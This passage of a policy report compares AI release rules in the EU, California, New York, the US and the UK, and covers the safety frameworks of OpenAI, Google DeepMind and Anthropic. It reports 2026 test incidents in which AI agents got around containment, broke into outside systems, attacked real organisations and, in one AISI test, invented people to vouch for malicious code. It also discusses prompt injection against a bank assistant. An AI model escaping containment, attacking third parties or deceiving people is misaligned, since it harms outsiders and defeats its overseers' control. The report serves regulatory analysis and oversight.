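After release, signatories must report serious incidents. BCLP lists the deadlines as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

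### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office could not enforce any of this until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million.

An implementing regulation, reproduced in the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), lets the Commission demand access to a model's source code, its weights and the computers that run it. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, which is sensible because a developer that can see the evaluators' questions can prepare its next model for them.

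The same regulation lets the Commission stop a provider from offering a model, even before opening formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious harm and a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act. This is the closest these laws come to an emergency power, but the Commission has to learn of the danger in time to use it. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the evaluation unit has 36 people, and that unit has to deal with every major laboratory that sells in Europe.

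The AI Office faced its first test over two incidents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the OpenAI incident from a company blog post.

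The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that a company that ignores such a request gets a second one, and can be fined if it ignores that too.

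The Commission's tone hardened on 11 September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office some documents. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, October 2026), which cites Euronews. The companies had to list every case in which a model breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed since, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

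Formal investigations may follow in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Any case will have to deal with the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, and lawyers told Euronews that the exemption means the Act does not cover testing. Stanciuc reports the opposing view, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 gives this view some support because it covers risks that arise from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. If the lawyers are right, the EU can act on a dangerous model once a company offers it to customers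 but has little power over earlier tests.

### California's SB 53

In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. On 29 September 2025, he signed SB 53, a less strict bill with no such prohibition. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

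The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. It must also explain how the developer reviews its assessments before deciding whether to release a model.

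A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of behaviour, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The theft of $50 million from the bank's customers through hijacked assistants would fall far below the $1 billion threshold.

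SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how outsiders were involved. A large developer must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. An ordinary release check misses this internal use, because a company's own staff may use a model for months before any customer does.

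The law requires the developer to describe its tests and follow that description, but it does not specify any test. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue. A company could therefore break the law by releasing a model that it had committed in its framework to hold back, but the statute provides for a fine, not an order to withdraw the model.

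A developer could also change its framework before releasing a model. SB 53 allows this and gives the developer 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. If a model crossed a threshold, its developer could raise the threshold, release the model and publish the justification weeks later. Requiring developers to publish the change before release would be a simple improvement.

### New York's RAISE Act

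New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025, which barred large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December but wrote that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on amendments with the legislature, and she signed them on 27 March 2026.

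The final law appears not to include the release ban. The amendments brought the law into line with California's, which has no ban, and Davis Polk describes the final version as a set of duties to file disclosures, publish risk-management documents and report incidents. Large developers must also follow the frameworks they publish, as in California.

Morrison Foerster reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

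New York kept a rulemaking power that could matter more than the fines. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the Act. The office might require more detail about how developers test, so New York's law could become stricter than California's without another vote.

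### Federal pre-emption

A federal law could override both state laws. President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. An executive order cannot override a state statute; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling that the statute conflicts with federal law. In April 2026 Wiley wrote that the administration was still promoting a federal law to replace the patchwork of state laws.

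Such a law would now need support from Democrats, who won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom defended SB 53 partly by pointing to the lack of a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Congress could meet that argument by passing a law with its own testing duties, but not by only cancelling the states' rules.

The three laws compare as follows:

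| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenue over $500 million | Developers of frontier models, with revenue over $500 million |
| Who sets the pass mark | The developer, subject to review by the Commission | The developer | The developer, subject to any state rules |
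| What is due around release | A report to the AI Office, under the Code | A public report with summaries of risk assessments | Public risk documents and disclosures to the state |
| Can it stop a release? | Yes, if the Commission intervenes | No | Apparently not |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
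| Start | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

### What the firm and the bank can use

The software firm gains most from Article 53. If the laboratory has signed the Code's separate transparency chapter, it must also answer the firm's reasonable requests for further information, normally within 14 days. The firm could argue that a known tendency to follow planted instructions is a limitation it needs to understand, and ask for the attack success rate. The laboratory might reply that a general warning is enough, and the article's list of minimum contents does not settle the matter.

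The firm can also complain to the AI Office, which has opened a channel for companies that build on general-purpose models. 高 writes that they can use it when a laboratory's documentation or cybersecurity falls short. This helps a small firm with no bargaining power, although a complaint will probably take longer to resolve than the firm can delay its product.

Article 53 requires a model's developer to give the documents to companies that integrate the model into an AI system. The bank only buys the finished assistant, so the developer does not have to give it the documents. The bank has to get the information from the firm, and their contract should require the firm to pass it on.

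California's transparency reports are useful to deployers anywhere, including a bank in Frankfurt, because they are public. Under the EU's Code, signatories send the full model report to the AI Office and publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The bank cannot learn from these public summaries whether its assistant is safe to connect to payments, because a laboratory can report in detail on biological weapons and network intrusion and leave out indirect prompt injection. The summaries may still help the bank choose tests. For instance, if outside evaluators got past the model's safeguards in a few hours, the bank should not count on those safeguards to stop a hostile customer.

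### Should developers write their own rules?

The main argument for letting developers write their own frameworks is that testing methods change faster than laws. If a law had required the prompt injection tests that OpenAI has since dropped, developers would still have to run them, even though they now reveal almost nothing. Developers also know their models better than officials do, and a company that invents a better test can adopt it at once.

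Publishing a threshold puts some pressure on a company to keep to it. Employees, journalists and rivals can compare the threshold with what the company does, and under SB 53 breaking a published promise is a violation. Before these laws, a company could abandon its policy without legal consequences.

The argument against this approach is that developers set the tests for their own models. For example, one of the release conditions in xAI's August 2025 framework was that a model should lie in fewer than half of cases on MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to be dishonest. A model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. The threshold was public and measurable, as a good criterion should be, but it was far too lax.

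A developer may also be able to avoid a requirement if its own framework is vague enough to interpret in its favour. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cyber capability as high, and the group argued that the company's framework, which it had written itself, then required safeguards against misaligned behaviour that it had not put in place. OpenAI disputed this, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods.

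Test results can make a developer's model look safer than it is, even when nobody cheats. GPT-6 Astra looked safer in OpenAI's own injection test than in Gray Swan's, and under a law that requires only a summary of the developer's assessments, OpenAI could report just the better figure.

An open letter to EU leaders from the Future Society and other groups argues that the EU should build the capacity to check providers' claims about computing power and evaluation results, because the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The AI Office's experience supports this argument, since the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered did not satisfy the office.

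The speed of change is a good reason to let developers choose their testing methods, but a much weaker reason to let them decide how much danger is acceptable. A regulator could prohibit an outcome, such as the release of a model that gives a novice working help with a biological weapon, and leave the tests to experts. Hochul's complaint about specificity is fair against a bare ban on "unreasonable" risk, because developers would have to guess how a court would interpret it. But a public authority could supply the missing detail. New York's new office can make rules, and the Commission can tell a provider that its risk tiers are too lenient, but so far neither has published a minimum that every developer must meet.

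## Government testing before release: the United States and the United Kingdom

The US and British governments test some of the most capable AI models before the public can use them. Their testers mainly measure how well a model can hack. Neither country legally requires developers to hand over their models, and no test result automatically keeps a model off the market. The US government can still apply pressure in other ways. In June 2026, it used export controls to block two Anthropic models for several weeks.

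### The first agreements

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, the part of NIST now called CAISI, signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. That autumn the institute and its British counterpart, AISI, jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it. They measured what the model could do in biology, hacking and software development. The American team also tried publicly known jailbreaks, most of which got past the model's built-in safeguards.

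CAISI has also tested whether products withstand attack. In 2025 it found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a hijacking attack could take over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Such a finding would be useful to the bank in the running example because its assistant also acts for customers.

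AISI gets deeper access than any customer. Its *Incident Report* on a July 2026 test explains that the institute can switch off the filters developers use to block cyberattacks. But this access depends on the developers' goodwill, as events in September 2026 showed.

### The order of 2 June 2026

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* is an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to set up a testing process, which works as follows:

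1. Officials develop a classified benchmarking process to measure models' "advanced cyber capabilities", and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on crosses the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides. A model that does is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners".
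4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power and water supplies.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a laboratory plans to release its model to partners on 1 May and to the public on 1 June, the government could have it from 1 April, two months before public release. But the order does not require a gap between the two releases, so the laboratory could also release the model to the public on 2 May. And because the period is "up to" 30 days, a two-day review would also comply.

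An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The extra time would have mattered most to defenders, because testers may need only days to show that a model can find new flaws in widely used software, but hospitals and utilities can take months to install the fixes.

A model that crosses the threshold gets more attention from the government, but its developer may still release it. The order expressly states that its section on testing does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. In terms of the five parts of a release gate, the order has a threat and a test but gives nobody the authority to refuse a release.

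The American benchmark covers only hacking, whereas the EU's Code of Practice makes signatories assess four kinds of risk. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be a covered model unless it was also good at hacking. The NSA makes the central decision, and NIST, CAISI's parent body, has a consulting role.

### A framework the public cannot read

A White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline" of 1 August (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On 4 August officials discussed it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House does not plan to publish the framework (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

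What outsiders know comes mostly from people who spoke anonymously. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, gives the fullest account:

- The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national-security risk. One person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either condition.
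- Developers should submit a version as close as possible to the one they will launch.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the developer's own employees have limited access to it.

Testing a nearly finished version makes the results more relevant, because later training can change what a model does. But testers then find any problems after the developer has set a launch date, when there is little time to fix them.

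The limit on employees' access could be the most important item on the list, because most release rules don't cover a company's own use of its new models. But the limit would last at most 30 days, just before launch, so it would not apply to most of that use.

Leaving out open models is harder to defend. The order sets the threshold by hacking ability and does not mention whether a model is open or closed. A laboratory that discovers a serious problem in a model it runs on its own machines can switch the model off, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so testing before release matters more for open models. Nolan reports that some makers of open models also dislike the omission, because customers may prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

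People who otherwise disagree about regulation have criticised the secrecy. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), groups that want stronger rules urged Trump to publish the framework. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

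There is a good case for keeping the benchmark itself secret, because developers could train for published questions and attackers might learn from a detailed hacking test. Neither reason applies to the definition of a covered model, the length of the review or the way officials choose trusted partners. A small laboratory needs to know these things to decide whether to take part.

### Pressure outside the order

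The government began steering releases before the framework existed, even though the order calls the process voluntary. In June it put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government then worked with Anthropic on the models' security before letting them return. Officials also worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model.

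OpenAI agreed to the government's request to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at first. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that officials now decide which companies get early access to new models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Developers had previously made that choice themselves, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and told CNBC that their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

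One of CNBC's sources said the decisions would go through "Gold Eagle", a clearinghouse the administration launched in July. The June order does create a clearinghouse to find software vulnerabilities and distribute fixes, but it does not mention control over who may use a model.

The claim that partners need official approval depends on anonymous sources, and the White House disputes it. The June controls on Anthropic are not in doubt, however, and a developer that has seen them may think it cannot safely refuse a request for early access, whatever the order says. The arrangement therefore has some of the force of a licence, but it lacks the protections of a licensing law, which would normally publish the conditions for approval and let a company challenge a refusal. In August, Senator Mark Warner and four other Democrats asked the administration to explain its "unpredictable oversight"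 and opaque standards (Senator Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

### Washington and the British testers

On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) would usually have tested such models before release. Opus 5.5 was the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted to AISI. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director.

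A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report, the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. That is a reasonable aim if a model can find flaws in American networks, since every additional copy or login is another thing to protect. But a small team of government testers poses much less risk than a public release, and in this case the public got the models anyway.

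On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the policy, so that American developers could again give models to AISI before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately responded to Reuters' questions about the change.

AISI therefore seems to have access on the same terms as before, at the developers' discretion and with the US government's consent. On 1 December it published results from testing GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards off. It evidently has deep access to OpenAI's newest models again, although results published after a launch do not prove that AISI had the models before release.

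The episode exposed a weakness in the British arrangement. AISI may have the best public record of any government tester, but it depends for access to models on foreign companies that answer to another government. Britain could require a test before anyone sells a model in the UK, which would give AISI a legal claim to access. Some models would then probably reach British customers later than American ones.

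### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI each disclosed that AI agents had attacked real organisations or people during security tests. None of the attacks came from a customer misusing a released product.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the most serious case, an internal evaluation in which models had to solve 898 hacking exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that were stuck on these 198 got around the controls that should have cut them off from the internet, shared what they had learned, and looked for answers elsewhere. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took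 part.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with the contractor that ran the test environment.

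The three models involved behaved differently. Opus 4.7 reached a database of real records and carried on after recognising that the company was real. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers. It had considered that it might be on the real internet but decided it was not. An unreleased research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns against reading a trend into three uncontrolled incidents. Nolan reports that Meta disclosed a similar break-in by its Muse Spark 1.1 model, in an environment run by the same contractor.

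In 10 of 122 runs, AISI's agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so no model escaped containment. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. The project's maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of lasting harm, but acknowledges that human vigilance rather than a technical barrier stopped several of the attempts.

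#### Could a test before release have caught them?

A government review just before launch would have come too late for most of these incidents, because the models attacked outsiders while their developers were still finding out what they could do. Such a review would never have applied to OpenAI's research model. A reviewed model can also take part in an attack. Officials had worked with OpenAI on GPT-5.6 before its release on 9 July, and a few days later the model's Sol version took part in the attack on Hugging Face while running inside OpenAI with reduced safeguards.

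Testing the finished product might have been falsely reassuring. Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. A reviewer who tested only that version could correctly have called it much safer, but would have learned little about how the same model behaved in the laboratory.

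A test with the safeguards off can reveal the problem, as AISI's did, but AISI ran its test in late July, after both companies had begun offering the models. If AISI or CAISI had run such a test months earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic might have had a warning that their agents would cheat on impossible tasks. That test would have needed better containment than AISI's to avoid creating the same danger at a government site.

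Simpler precautions would have caught more. OpenAI already had software that checks its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these evaluations. The company says the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team had also noticed agents reaching the internet, but the people who handled the July incident did not know what that meant. At Anthropic, someone could have checked whether the test machines were online. A rule aimed at these failures would have to apply when a developer first lets a capable agent run, long before release.

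### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with Trump the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also lists protections against AI gaining unintended access to systems, as happened in the summer's incidents. Trump also planned a separate 10-person board to oversee AI safety.

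The accord apparently includes no government test before release and gives officials no power to stop a release. Neither of those accounts mentions such a test or power, and a voluntary commitment could not give officials a legal power. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "police yourselves". A company could launch its model even if an auditor reported that the company's controls had failed.

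Audits could still help with the failures of the summer. An outsider who asked OpenAI which evaluations its monitoring covered might have found the gap quickly. An audit of controls can cover all of a developer's models, including those it never releases, whereas a release test covers only one.

On 3 December the White House task force in charge of the accord set deadlines. The companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Reuters reported that they must form internal safety teams by the same date, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. So the auditors will start a month before they have a common standard to audit against. They can use that month to learn how each company works, but companies will also have a chance to propose their own standards before the common one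 is due.

### Proposals for mandatory reviews

In the week of the accord, Senator Warner tried to pass a bill that would have made reviews of advanced models mandatory. A Republican objection blocked it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*), and Warner promised to keep trying.

Warner had also introduced a milder bill, the Secure AI Act. It would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model at least 21 days before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. That is shorter than the order's maximum of 30 days, but it would be a guaranteed minimum. The NSA could not refuse approval or make the developer fix anything. If it found on day 20 that a model could shut down power stations, it would have to either persuade the developer to delay the release or use a power granted by another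 law.

Three proposals from the House and Senate in late 2026 would go further. Hashim and colleagues explain that the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval for every advanced model. SAFE would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before any internal use, so only SAFE's test would clearly come early enough to matter in a case like OpenAI's. Most of SAFE's provisions would take effect after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately.

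In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. Under his plan, the government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

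Unlike a release test, the waiting period restricts how a developer uses its own model. It would give evaluators time to study a new model before the model starts writing code and running experiments for its successor. A hidden fault in the model could spread to the successor through that work.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". The term describes rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, usually because those companies helped write them. Sacks had made a different objection in July, after the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that nearly matched the best American ones. He wrote that other countries "won't play by our rules if we bog ourselves down".

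Sacks's charge deserves serious consideration because Anthropic can bear embedded evaluators and a 90-day wait far more easily than a start-up can, and a handful of large companies already had privileged access to the unpublished framework. But Congress could exempt smaller developers, as California does with its revenue threshold, and the waiting period would most burden companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. His July objection is harder to address through legislative drafting, because an American review does nothing about a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and a long review may give that model's developer time to catch up.

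The measures and proposals compare as follows:

| Measure | Test or access before release | Can the government stop a release? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June order | Voluntary, for up to 30 days | No | In effect |
| White House accord | None reported | No | Signed by six companies |
| Secure AI Act | Mandatory NSA access for at least 21 days | No | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluation by independent organisations | Yes | Bill |
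| MONITOR Act | Evaluation by independent organisations | Yes, every advanced model needs approval | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Tests by government evaluators inside the company | Yes | Discussion draft |
| Amodei's plan | Outside tests and evaluators inside the company | It could block risky training | Essay |

A new Congress meets in January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

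### What deployers get

The June order names community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities among the operators it wants to help. Suppose the bank in the running example is a community bank in Ohio. The order would let it receive some things and keep others from it:

| Item | Who can receive it under the order |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's methods | Officials with clearance, because the process is classified |
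| The assessment of a particular model | Developers and researchers, "as appropriate" |
| Early access to a covered model | Trusted partners that the developer and the government choose |
| AI-enabled security tools, sometimes including covered models | Agencies and critical-infrastructure operators |
| Repairs for software flaws | Operators, through the clearinghouse |

The bank mainly gains time to repair its ordinary software. If government testers or trusted partners use a new model to find a flaw in a common web server, the clearinghouse can send out the repair before criminals get the model. The bank can benefit without seeing a test score, but it needs staff who can install the repair quickly, and a small bank may have two people to look after all its computers.

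The order does not list operators among those who receive assessments, so the bank would not learn from it how close the model behind its assistant came to the threshold. A hacking score would be of limited use to the bank anyway, because it does not predict whether the assistant will obey an instruction hidden in a payment reference. Results like CAISI's on ChatGPT Agent would be much more useful, but the order's benchmark does not call for that kind of test.

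AISI and CAISI are more useful to a deployer than the NSA because they both publish some of their findings, even though the NSA may know more. The bank can also have its software firm ask the laboratory whether a government body tested the model and whether that body tried to hijack it. The laboratory may reply that it cannot discuss the review. The order provides for nondisclosure terms that protect the developer's secrets, but the framework is unpublished, so the bank cannot check whether those terms also stop a developer from telling its customers what the testers found.

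## How companies decide on release

The developer decides whether to release a new model. Neither the US nor the British government can ordinarily block a release, and the June 2026 order did not create that power. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind make the decision under written safety frameworks, which describe the abilities each company considers dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic (2026) calls its framework voluntary, although laws such as California's now require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

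### Three frameworks

OpenAI has the most explicit rule on hacking. Its *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) sets two levels. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if, without human help, it can produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against many critical systems with strong defences. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw still unknown to the software's maker. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal.

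OpenAI will not deploy a model it rates High until the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a model it rates Critical, OpenAI also requires such safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership decides whether they are enough.

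OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risk had really changed, to announce the adjustment, and to stay more protective than the rival.

Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which is now at version 3.1, is dated 17 April. The September 2025 version set the level for hacking at the point where a model helps attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google DeepMind (2025) describes early-warning tests, followed by a broader assessment that ends in an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, the company must also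 write a safety case, an argument that it has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. A corporate governance body must approve it before general release.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, and the latest version is 3.4, dated 8 July 2026. The company now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and risk reports that estimate the danger from all its deployed models. In 2024 it listed hacking as an ability to investigate, defined as the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", but it set no threshold. Its notes on revisions up to May 2026 mention thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for AI research, but none for hacking.

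| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 | 3.4, July 2026 |
| Hacking threshold | High and Critical | A critical capability level | None in its revision notes up to May 2026 |
| Evaluation | Benchmarks and expert trials | Early-warning tests, then a broader assessment | Risk reports covering all deployed models |
| Safeguards required | Enough to "sufficiently minimize" severe harm; at Critical, during development too | Enough to support a safety case | No fixed set for hacking in those notes |
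| Who decides | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | A corporate governance body | The company; its trust can request outside review |
| Rivals | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protection | Says security measures work fully only if the industry adopts them | An appendix of commitments related to competitors |

None of the three companies publishes a number that its safeguards must reach before it releases a model with dangerous hacking ability. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, approved of most of Google's changes but found that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders. OpenAI does the same. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique, said that the High threshold for hacking was vague, that the Critical threshold seemed extremely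 high, and that it was unclear how much assurance would be enough. A model met the Critical threshold less than a year and a half after that critique.

### Claude Mythos Preview: a few users first

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI acknowledged that its simulated networks then had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result did not show that the model could beat an alert security team. Anthropic reported evidence of a more immediate danger, saying the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

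Anthropic gave access to the model to about 50 organisations at first and about 200 by June, rather than releasing it to the public. These organisations had to use it for defensive work, such as finding and fixing flaws in their own software and in widely used open-source software. Anthropic also wanted them to share what they learned.

Like the June order's early access for trusted partners, the plan relied on defenders having time to fix flaws before criminals got equally capable models. The Decoder reports that AISI sees the lag between closed models and freely downloadable ones as time for this work. In AISI's 2025 tests, downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind in hacking ability, but the gap had since shrunk to about four months. AISI cautioned that this trend could not be used to predict how soon downloadable models would match Mythos Preview, which had made an unusually large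 jump.

Anthropic's revision notes did not require it to limit access. At the start of April, the company had clarified that it remained free to pause development even where its policy did not require a pause. The limited release therefore looks like a judgement by Anthropic's managers rather than the result of a threshold. It was probably a good judgement, but they could apparently have released the model widely without breaking a published rule on hacking.

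Limited access also excludes most defenders. A small bank, for example, would probably not have been chosen for one of the first 50 places. It can install its suppliers' patches, but it cannot use the model to check software it wrote itself.

### GPT-6 Astra: "Critical" and on sale

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that Astra, a model it was still developing, might be rated Critical for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, and the company released the model two days later. Astra was the first model OpenAI had given that rating.

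#### Why OpenAI rated it Critical

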